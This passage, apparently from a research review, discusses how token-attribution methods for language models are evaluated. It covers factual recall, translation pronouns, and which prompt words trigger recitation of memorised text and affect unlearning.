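| Random order | 14.2 | 22.8 | 50.6 | 52.4 |
| Attention, last layer | 5.3 | 24.8 | 22.0 | 82.0 |
| Attention, mean | 6.6 | 25.8 | 17.1 | 89.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.9 | 24.5 | 17.9 | 79.5 |
| LTP | 5.8 | 33.9 | 17.7 | 92.5 |

On the factual sentences, removing the tokens ranked highest by last-layer attention disrupts the model's prediction, but keeping only those tokens recovers it hardly better than keeping random ones. One would expect this from a method that picks the words just before the answer, such as "city of", because the model needs them to continue the sentence but can't identify the city from them alone. LTP does almost as well on disruption and much better on recovery, so its top tokens probably include more of the words that identify the fact.

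The two tasks also differ in which tokens the researchers could remove. In the factual sentences, they could remove any token except the special markers, so a word like "of" was ranked against the name. In the reading task, they removed words only from the paragraph and left the question and the end of the prompt intact, to avoid cutting the text just before the answer. This preserves the grammar that leads into the prediction, so the scores depend more on the information in the paragraph. A similar test of factual recall could keep "is in the city of" and rank only the words before it.

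This test counts a token as important if zeroing it changes the model's output probability. That avoids relying on human intuition, but it also means the decisive word isn't known in advance. SQuAD marks where the answer is in each paragraph, but the published scores don't include how often LTP ranked a word of the answer first. The scores also come from unnatural inputs, which is the usual problem with perturbation tests.

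Jantsch and colleagues write that other models reproduce the same ordering, but on Qwen3-4B, DePass did better than LTP on facts. DePass, which follows each token's contribution forward through the network, scored 20.5 on recovery minus disruption, compared with 15.8 for LTP.

Tests of LTP's settings on film reviews match the agreement benchmark on one point. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were best when they covered both the content that attention and feed-forward layers pass on and how the model selects that content. Recovery minus disruption was 38.3 with the default settings, which cover both, 27.4 when all the credit went to the content, and 6.5 when all of it went to the parts that select the content.

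### A science question after a story

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use 2,000 test items that each join an irrelevant passage from a story to a passage that answers a science question, followed by the question. In their example, a woman returns to her village after a storm, the next sentence states that photosynthesis occurs mainly in leaves, and the question is where in the plant photosynthesis takes place. The method has to explain the first token of the answer, "leaves". "Village" and "storm" are content words, but they shouldn't affect the answer.

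HETA scores token $i$ by

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention-weighted information that reaches the position of the prediction. $S_i$ measures how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes (the curvature), which can reveal an influence when the gradient is close to zero. $I_i$ is the change in the model's predicted probabilities when the token is masked. Both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 0.5.

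The main measure on this dataset subtracts the story's total score from the science passage's. HETA came first on all four models, with 4.25 to 5.10, and ReAgent second, with 3.35 to 3.78. Integrated Gradients got between −0.41 and −0.28. But the numbers don't fit the definition, because HETA's scores are never negative and Pramanik and colleagues normalise the paragraph's total to one, so the difference can't exceed 1. Until the scale is clear, the size of HETA's lead means little, though the order of the methods may still be informative.

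The measure also can't separate content words from function words. A method that gave all its credit to "the" and "in" in the science passage would get a perfect score, because every token in the right passage counts. A method that favoured late tokens would do equally well, since the science passage always comes second. Swapping the two passages in half of the items would remove that advantage.

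Pramanik and colleagues do have an answer key for individual words. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking each marked the answer and the words supporting it, and the key contains the words both chose. The two models agreed closely (F1 score of 0.91). Language models produced these labels, although one table calls the tokens "human-annotated", so matching the labels measures plausibility, as it did with GPT-4o's list for *Alice*.

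The key could be wrong even for a perfectly chosen passage. A large model has probably learned that photosynthesis happens in leaves, so it could answer from the question alone. The words "plant" and "photosynthesis" in the question would then determine the answer. Keeping only the questions that the model gets wrong without the passage would make the passage necessary.

### Pronouns in translation

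In translation, an earlier word can determine the correct pronoun. In "I bought a lamp. It is broken", the German for "it" is "sie" because "Lampe" is feminine. For a table, which is masculine in German, it would be "er". Mohammed and Niculae (2024) ran an older test of this kind in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*. They gave models two earlier sentences with their translations, then the new sentence and its correct translation up to the pronoun. They measured the share of total attribution that went to the antecedent, the word the pronoun refers to. They used 2,000 examples from ContraPro, a collection of film and television subtitles in which a program had marked the antecedents.

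Among the five models examined, the antecedent's share of the attribution was lowest in EuroLLM-9B and TowerInstruct 7B, the two best translators. ALTI-Logit and removing tokens from the input both gave this result. The share for the earlier sentences as a whole was highest in TowerInstruct, so that model seemed to use the context without concentrating on the antecedent.

A low score could mean that the method missed the word or that the model didn't use it. The models were poor at this task. Given five earlier sentence pairs, TowerInstruct 7B produced the right pronoun in 30.7 per cent of the German examples and 39.5 per cent of the French ones. Guessing would give 33.3 and 50 per cent, although a correct pronoun in an unexpected place also counts as wrong. A small translation model that Mohammed and Niculae trained reached 56.2 and 65.0 per cent.

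Mohammed and Niculae also replaced the antecedents with words of a different gender. This lowered the language models' accuracy by 3.6 to 7.8 points in German and by 7.0 to 11.3 points in French, so the models did use the antecedent some of the time. A fair test of attribution would include only the examples in which the replacement changed the model's choice of pronoun, because only those confirm that the antecedent mattered. It would also use attribution to explain why the model preferred, for example, "sie" to "er". Mohammed and Niculae instead explained the correct pronoun on its own, even where the model would have written another.

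In German, the noun may not be the only right answer. The article "die" in "die Lampe" marks the noun as feminine, so a model that has already processed the German sentence could get the gender from the article. The article, a function word, would then deserve part of the credit.

### A function word that decides beside a topic word that does not

A test that separates the two properties needs a sentence in which a function word determines the output and a prominent content word doesn't affect it. Nouns like "sheep", with the same form in the singular and the plural, make this possible:

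| Beginning of the sentence | Word that decides between "are" and "is" | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| The keys on the table | keys | keys |
| In Wonderland, these sheep on the hill | these | sheep |

In the second sentence, "Wonderland" is a context-bearing keyword and "sheep" is the subject, but only "these" shows that the verb should be plural. A method that finds output-predictive tokens should rank "keys" first in the first sentence and "these" first in the second. A method that favours content words would also choose "keys" in the first, but "sheep" or "Wonderland" in the second. If it chose "sheep", it would count as correct on both sentences under the agreement benchmark's rules, because a parser would identify "sheep" as the subject.

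The researcher can confirm the answers on the model being tested. Replacing "these" with "this" should reverse the model's preference between "are" and "is", while replacing "sheep" with "deer" or "Wonderland" with "Scotland" should barely change the difference between the two verbs' logits. The researcher would discard sentences that fail either check. All the replacements produce ordinary English, so the checks don't depend on how the model handles damaged text.

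The same sentences would show whether a method traces information back to its source. By the middle layers, the model may have copied the plural information from "these" to the position of "sheep". Attention from the end of the sentence could then favour "sheep", although the information came from "these". LRP should trace the information back to "these", the function word.

Comparing LRP's scores for the difference between "are" and "is" with its scores for "are" alone would also test whether the choice of target determines which word ranks first. English has few nouns like "sheep", so most of the sentences would need to come from templates. Arras and colleagues chose Wikipedia text to avoid short artificial sentences, but templates give control over which word determines the verb.

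## Which words trigger memorised text, and what attribution can add

A parser can find the subject of a verb, but no comparable tool can find the words that make a model recite a book, so researchers change the prompt and see whether the recitation stops. In some of these experiments, recall depended on a single word. Others suggest that a passage can have several cues, and that word order and where the prompt begins can matter as much as the words.

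### One changed word

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test. They used GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with public training data, and counted a paragraph as memorised if the model reproduced the second 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50. Of 13,450 paragraphs, 442 met this criterion. They then replaced the tokens of a prompt one at a time with random tokens and let the model continue.

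One of the memorised paragraphs is a sign-up form for a newsletter about Washington. Changing "email" in "Please enter a valid email address" cut the exact match from 50 tokens to 5, although the word comes about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt. A second "email", in "offers via email from" just before the end, was left unchanged. So the match depended on where the word appeared, which a list of keywords can't show.

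Few words had such a large effect. On average, changes near the end of the prompt disrupted the continuation most, and memorised paragraphs were harder to disrupt than others. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) hypothesises that redundancy in the text explains such differences between memorised and non-memorised text. If several parts of a prompt predict the same continuation, losing one has little effect.

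The exact match also exaggerates some effects, because it stops counting at the first wrong token. In another paragraph, after a change to the prompt, the model wrote "03 in your inbox every week" instead of "three actions in your inbox every week" and then continued with the original text. The exact match is zero, although the model reproduced almost all of the text. The prompt already contained the same sentence once, so the model may have copied the altered token from there.

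Stoehr and colleagues connect recall with rare words through one attention head in an early layer. This head attended less to more common tokens, with a correlation of −0.97. They suggest that the model may treat a paragraph as a "bag of its rare words" and use that to look up the rest. However, they measured the head's attention over all their paragraphs, most of which the model had not memorised, so attending more to rare words isn't specific to recall. A bag of words also has no order, which fits poorly with the "email" example. Their memorised paragraphs include web code and trademark notices, which may have different cues from a novel.

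### Passages without a single trigger

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, doubted that one trigger could account for a whole passage. They took partly trained Pythia models and continued training two copies of each. One copy's training data repeatedly included a set of new texts, while the control copy's data was almost the same but without them. The control shows what the model would have generated without training on those texts.

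The control model also predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the memorised passages. Knowledge of English or of common web text is enough to predict these tokens, so it makes no sense to look for a memory cue for them.

To find out what the recitation depended on, Huang and colleagues replaced the internal vector at one prompt token, in one layer, with a vector from a random text. They checked whether a given token of the recitation changed. As the recitation went on, fewer of its tokens depended on the prompt. Many depended instead on nearby grammar, for example when an object depends on its verb. In texts with no clear structure, the memorised tokens depended more on rare words in the prompt. They conclude that no single internal state at the prompt encodes the whole passage.

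This is good evidence that no single prompt word is needed to trigger the later tokens, but it doesn't show that those tokens are unrelated to the prompt. If either of two prompt words could produce a token, changing one vector at a time would make the token look independent of both. The words already recited also stayed in place, and they can cue the tokens that follow.

Huang and colleagues also inserted texts with their tokens shuffled. In most cases the models memorised shorter stretches of these than of the originals. This suggests that recall needs more than something unique to look up, since shuffled texts are full of unusual sequences and would otherwise be easy to memorise.

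### The beginning of the text

Both of these studies used small, old models. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained Llama-style models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on web pages mixed with books from Project Gutenberg. They controlled how often each book segment appeared. The largest model saw 500 of the segments 128 times each. When given the first 50 tokens of each of these segments, it reproduced the next 8,000 tokens exactly for 248 segments.

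Recall fell sharply when the prompt started a little later in the segment. Longer prompts reduced the loss but never eliminated it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models use the earliest tokens as anchors for retrieval. They also trained a model that could not attend to the marker at the start of each segment. It recalled the segments just as well when prompted from the beginning, so the opening words can serve as the cue without the marker.

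In these experiments, every repetition of a segment appeared at the same position in the model's input. Position should matter less for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, because the web contains many copies of the book and training pipelines cut them in different places. Consistent with this, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 811 of the *Alice* passages that Dinh and colleagues cut at regular intervals.

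When Dinh and colleagues altered LXT's keywords, the prose that followed was poor, possibly because the model could no longer recall the memorised text. Xu and colleagues' results for models trained on mixed data fit this explanation. Prompts that failed to trigger recall also led to repetitive and incoherent text, even though no function words had been changed. However, a model trained only on the books kept writing coherently after it lost its recall.

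When a language model fills a gap in a memorised excerpt, the text before the gap seems to matter more for recall than the text after it. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained Llama 3.2 models to fill gaps using the text on both sides. The text after a gap was not enough for the models to recall a memorised excerpt, and recall still depended strongly on the text before it.

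Users also rarely give a model only an extract from a book. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) placed other documents before 50,000 extracts from web pages and measured the probability of each extract's next 32 tokens. They used three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They counted an extract as exposed if the log-probability of its continuation was above −16, an average probability of about 0.61 per token.

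Prompts of 128 tokens exposed much the same extracts whether the added document was relevant, irrelevant or absent. With 32-token prompts, the added text mattered more. It more often prevented recall than enabled it, but some extracts were exposed only when another document came first. Most of these changes involved extracts close to the threshold, where any small disturbance can change the result. Satvaty and colleagues also had no control model, so some of the exposed extracts may be predictable text rather than memorised text. Still, the pattern fits the idea that long prompts contain many more cues than short ones.

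### Facts and passages

When a model recalls a fact, tracing experiments usually point to the subject, such as "France" in "The capital of France is". Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, note that Meng and colleagues (2022) analysed only the subject in their tracing work. Wang and Xu extended the analysis to the relation, "capital" in this example, using Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and 26 kinds of fact.

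The method has three steps. The model first processes the normal prompt, and the researchers store its internal vectors. They then add random noise to the subject's embeddings, which makes the right answer less likely. Finally, they put the stored vectors back one at a time. The score of the vector at layer $l$ and position $j$ is the probability that it restores:

$$\mathrm{SES}(h_{l,j}) = P(o \mid s^*, r, \text{ with } h_{l,j} \text{ restored}) - P(o \mid s^*, r)$$

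Here $o$ is the right answer, $s^*$ is the noisy subject and $r$ is the relation. If noise in "France" reduced the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one vector raised it to 0.7, that vector would score 0.6. Adding the noise to the relation instead gives a score for the relation.

When noise was added to the subject or the relation, nearly all the high scores were at that part's own tokens, whichever part came first in the prompt. This follows partly from the method, since restoring a vector at "France" repairs the damage near its source. The relation also appeared as a cue only because Wang and Xu added noise to it. An experiment that adds noise only to the subject therefore can't show that the subject is the only cue, and we can't learn anything about "the" or "of" by adding noise to other words.

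Training texts state a fact such as the capital of France in many wordings that share the subject and the relation, whereas the opening of *Alice* nearly always appears verbatim. A model could therefore learn to recall the opening from a sequence such as "tired of sitting by her", even though each of these words is common.

The beginning of the answer can be a powerful cue. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested this on factual questions by giving models the first token of the answer. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 77.0 to 89.2 per cent and that of the 70B model from 90.9 to 94.9 per cent. Smaller models gained more, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rising from 40.2 to 68.1 per cent. Part of the gain must come from easier guessing, because the first token rules out most wrong answers. But in some of the failures, the model had probably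 stored the fact and could not retrieve it without the cue. The cue was not in the question, so no attribution over the question's words could have found it.

### Two words that need or replace each other

Clues often identify something only in combination. In an item from *IRC-Bench* (2026), a man recalls leaving the Navy in 1966 and working in the warehouse of a national department store in Redwood City. The task is to identify the store, Montgomery Ward, and neither "warehouse" nor "Redwood City" would be enough alone.

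Dinh and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their key-projection method. "White Rabbit" is a better keyword for *Alice* than "rabbit", but the method can't treat the two words as one term. The same difficulty affects any method that gives each token a single score. Suppose that a model recites a line about the White Rabbit with these probabilities, which are invented:

| Words in the prompt | If both words are needed | If either word is enough |
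|---|---|---|
| "white" and "rabbit" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| only "white" | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| only "rabbit" | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If both words are needed, removing either one lowers the probability by 0.85, so both score highly. If either is enough, both score zero. A test that starts without the words and adds one at a time misses them when both are needed and finds them when either is enough.

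Shapley values average over the two orders in which the words could arrive. They give each word 0.425 in both columns. The scores are identical, although in one case deleting a single word stops the recitation and in the other it has no effect. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to measure the interaction between the words:

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{white}) - f(\text{rabbit}) + f(\text{neither})$$

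This value is 0.85 when the model needs both words and −0.85 when either one is enough. A value of zero would mean that the two words' effects on the probability add up.

Testing every combination of tokens soon becomes impractical. A prompt of 50 tokens contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and a passage of 512 tokens contains 130,816 pairs. If attribution reduces the passage to 20 candidates, only 190 pairs remain. Narrowing the search in this way is probably the most useful thing attribution can do in finding memory cues. Removing tokens one at a time is a poor way to choose the candidates, because when either of two words is enough to trigger the text, removing just one has no effect and both are missed. LRP has a better chance of finding them, because both words may have contributed to the logit.

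### Memory or supplied text

A model that reproduces a passage may not be remembering it. If a search tool has put the passage into the prompt, the model could copy it from there or recall it from training, and the output would look the same. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for a difference inside the model. They ran it with and without the supplied text and compared its internal vectors at the last token:

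$$\mathrm{LTS}_\ell = \langle h_\ell^c - h_\ell^0,\ v_\ell \rangle$$

The vectors $h_\ell^c$ and $h_\ell^0$ come from layer $\ell$ with and without the text, and $v_\ell$ is the direction in which the differences between them vary most. A simple classifier then used the values from several layers to predict whether the text had been in the training data.

Across nine models, the classifier's average AUC was 0.836, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best methods based on the text's probability averaged 0.572. But the Wikipedia passages from the training data were written before March 2017 and the others after February 2018, so the classifier may have partly detected when a passage was written. Yu and colleagues got similar results with passages on similar topics, but the dates still differed. On a different benchmark, MIMIR, the signal largely disappeared.

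Even if the classifier does detect exposure in training, it can't show that the model used its memory for a particular output, as Yu and colleagues make clear. It also can't identify the word that started a recitation, because its measurements are of layers and all come from a single token position. The measurements might help at an earlier stage, as evidence of which texts the model has seen.

### Finding the cues in one passage

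The opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, up to the word before "bank", shows how attribution and intervention can work together. The numbers in this example are invented.

The researcher first has to establish that the model remembers the line. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) compares the probability of a continuation $s$ after the prompt $p$ with its probability without any prompt:

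$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)}$$

A name like "United States of America" gets a low ratio because it is likely whatever the prompt. A high ratio shows that the prompt matters, but this could be due to grammar or topic rather than memorisation. A model trained without the book is a better control. Even an exact match doesn't prove memorisation, since *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites earlier findings that models can complete texts word for word without having seen them verbatim.

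The target should be a word that a reader would struggle to guess. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) found that such surprising words identify memorised book passages more precisely than whole continuations do. Its examples include "loam", in a sentence about a head resting on soft ground, and common words in unusual settings. These words are outputs rather than cues, but they show where a cue must have worked. "Bank" is a reasonable target, with "sofa" as the foil if the target is contrastive.

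An attribution method such as AttnLRP then scores each word in the prompt. To correct for word frequency, the researcher can compare each word's score with its usual score at a similar distance from the target in passages that the model hasn't memorised. Each of those passages needs its own target and foil.

| Word | Score for "bank" minus "sofa" | Usual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
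| the (the last word) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| sister | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| tired | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| by | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

"The" ranks second before the correction and last after it, because it scores just as highly in text that the model has never seen. "By" remains a candidate. The correction removes words that have the same effect in any text, whereas a list of banned function words would have removed "by" without any evidence.

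Public training data offers another way to check candidates. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) uses attribution to pick the five input tokens with the most influence on an output, then looks up how often they occurred together with that output in the training corpus. This can show that the model had a chance to learn the connection, but not that it used the connection to produce the output.

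To test whether the candidates are cues, the researcher replaces them with plausible words, such as "Emma" for "Alice" and "cousin" for "sister", and lets the model continue the text. Each row of the next table covers many different replacements. The last column shows the effect of replacing the matched controls described earlier. In practice the prompt would have to be longer, because a 15-word sentence has few suitable controls.

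| Words replaced | Model still recites the line | Same, after replacing the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 95% | 98% |
| sister | 93% | 97% |
| tired | 96% | 97% |
| by | 94% | 95% |
| Alice and sister | 30% | 95% |

Replacing any one word has little effect. Replacing "Alice" and "sister" together stops most of the recitations, while replacing two control words doesn't. This suggests that the model can recall the line from either word. The attribution scores had pointed to both words but couldn't have shown that either one is enough.

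The cue might also include the order of the words. *OWL* (2025) includes a test where models must supply the missing name in a book passage with its words shuffled. *GhazalBench* (2026), by contrast, gives models the first verse of a poem and two striking words from the second. In the *Alice* example, the researcher could change only the word order. If "by her sister, tired of sitting" no longer led to the book's next words, the order would be part of the cue. Reordering can also make a sentence awkward, so the researcher needs to run the same control on text the model hasn't memorised. Because of Xu and colleagues' results, the researcher should also start the prompt at several places in the book.

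The last check is to make the same replacements in a new story about a girl called Alice and her sister. If they worsen the model's predictions just as much there, the effect isn't specific to the book.

The search should continue even after a clean result for "Alice and sister". In 30 per cent of cases the model still recited the line, so something else in the prompt must have triggered it. The researcher should replace all the candidates at once and, if the model still recites the line, test groups of words that attribution ranked low.

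### Unlearning with the wrong words

Finding cues matters most to people who want a model to forget something, perhaps because it is private or copyrighted. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. According to Dinh and colleagues, Eldan and Russinovich replaced words specific to the books with generic placeholders, then retrained the model on the altered text. The model became much worse at recalling facts about the books, but it also lost some of its other abilities.

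Dinh and colleagues take this as evidence that such keywords are retrieval cues. The evidence is indirect, because the names are also part of what the retraining is meant to remove. Retraining can stop a model from producing "Hogwarts" as well as from responding to it. To test whether the names are cues, one would change only the prompt and keep the same model.

It is also hard to know whether forgetting has worked. Huang and colleagues tested three other unlearning methods on GPT-Neo 125M. Gradient ascent trains the model to find a passage less likely, sparse fine-tuning does this with only a small share of the weights, and neuron pruning switches off selected neurons. The researchers then tried about 1,000 altered versions of each 50-token prompt. In some versions the prompt started or ended at a different place, and in others they had replaced words with similar ones. The table gives the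 average length of the longest match, in tokens:

| Method | Original prompt | Prompts with different boundaries | Prompts with similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

With gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, altered prompts raised the share of passages recovered in full from 22 to 56 per cent. These figures use the best result from many attempts, so a typical altered prompt would recover less. Some of the prompts with different boundaries also included up to 20 tokens of the continuation, but the prompts with similar words included none and still recovered 7 to 12 more tokens. The memorised text had survived, and the methods had mainly weakened its connection to one wording of the prompt. Neuron pruning resisted the new prompts best, but often made the model repeat itself.

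Choosing tokens by type may not help much. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) suppresses memorised text in Pythia-2.8B with a gate that acts at selected token positions. In a sample of 200 sequences, the unmodified model reproduced 111. The researchers tested the gate on 505 sequences and then excluded different kinds of token from it:

| Tokens excluded from the gate | Sequences reproduced exactly | Perplexity |
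|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 24.69 |
| Function words | 8.9% | 24.26 |
| Entities (names and the like) | 9.1% | 24.48 |
| Numbers, entities and function words | 9.9% | 23.95 |

Excluding function words from the intervention let the model reproduce about two more sequences, and excluding entities about three more. Neither class was essential, since intervening on the remaining positions still interrupted most recitations. This test measures where an intervention can stop a recitation, which may not be where the cue is. But the results don't support a method that targets only names or only function words.

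Another approach is to prevent memorisation. *ExpShield* (2024) calls tokens that are hard to predict "memorization triggers", on the theory that a model memorises a text mostly by learning these. Removing them from the training text reduced the AUC of a test for whether the model had seen the text to 0.56, close to chance, compared with 0.68 when the same number of random tokens were removed. Despite the name, these are tokens the model learns to produce, and not necessarily the ones that later prompt it to reproduce the text.

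*Apertus* (2025) trained two open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and masked selected tokens during training so that the models never learned to predict them. Verbatim recall of book passages stayed at baseline however often the models had seen a passage, with prompts of 50 to 5,000 tokens. The paper suggests that masking kept the models from relying on a text's opening tokens. This approach needs no list of cues, but it can't help with a model that has already memorised a book.

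For such a model, the effect of a mistake depends on which words are on the list. If unlearning weakens the response to "had", "in" and "could", it will affect nearly every sentence the model processes, and the model may write worse whether or not it forgets *Alice*. If the list contains only "Alice", "Dinah" and "caterpillar", the model will probably still write well, but a sentence without those words may still prompt it to reproduce the passage. Testing the original prompt again would not reveal this. Satvaty and colleagues found extracts that could be recovered only when an unrelated document came first, so a prompt that fails on its own can work in a different context.
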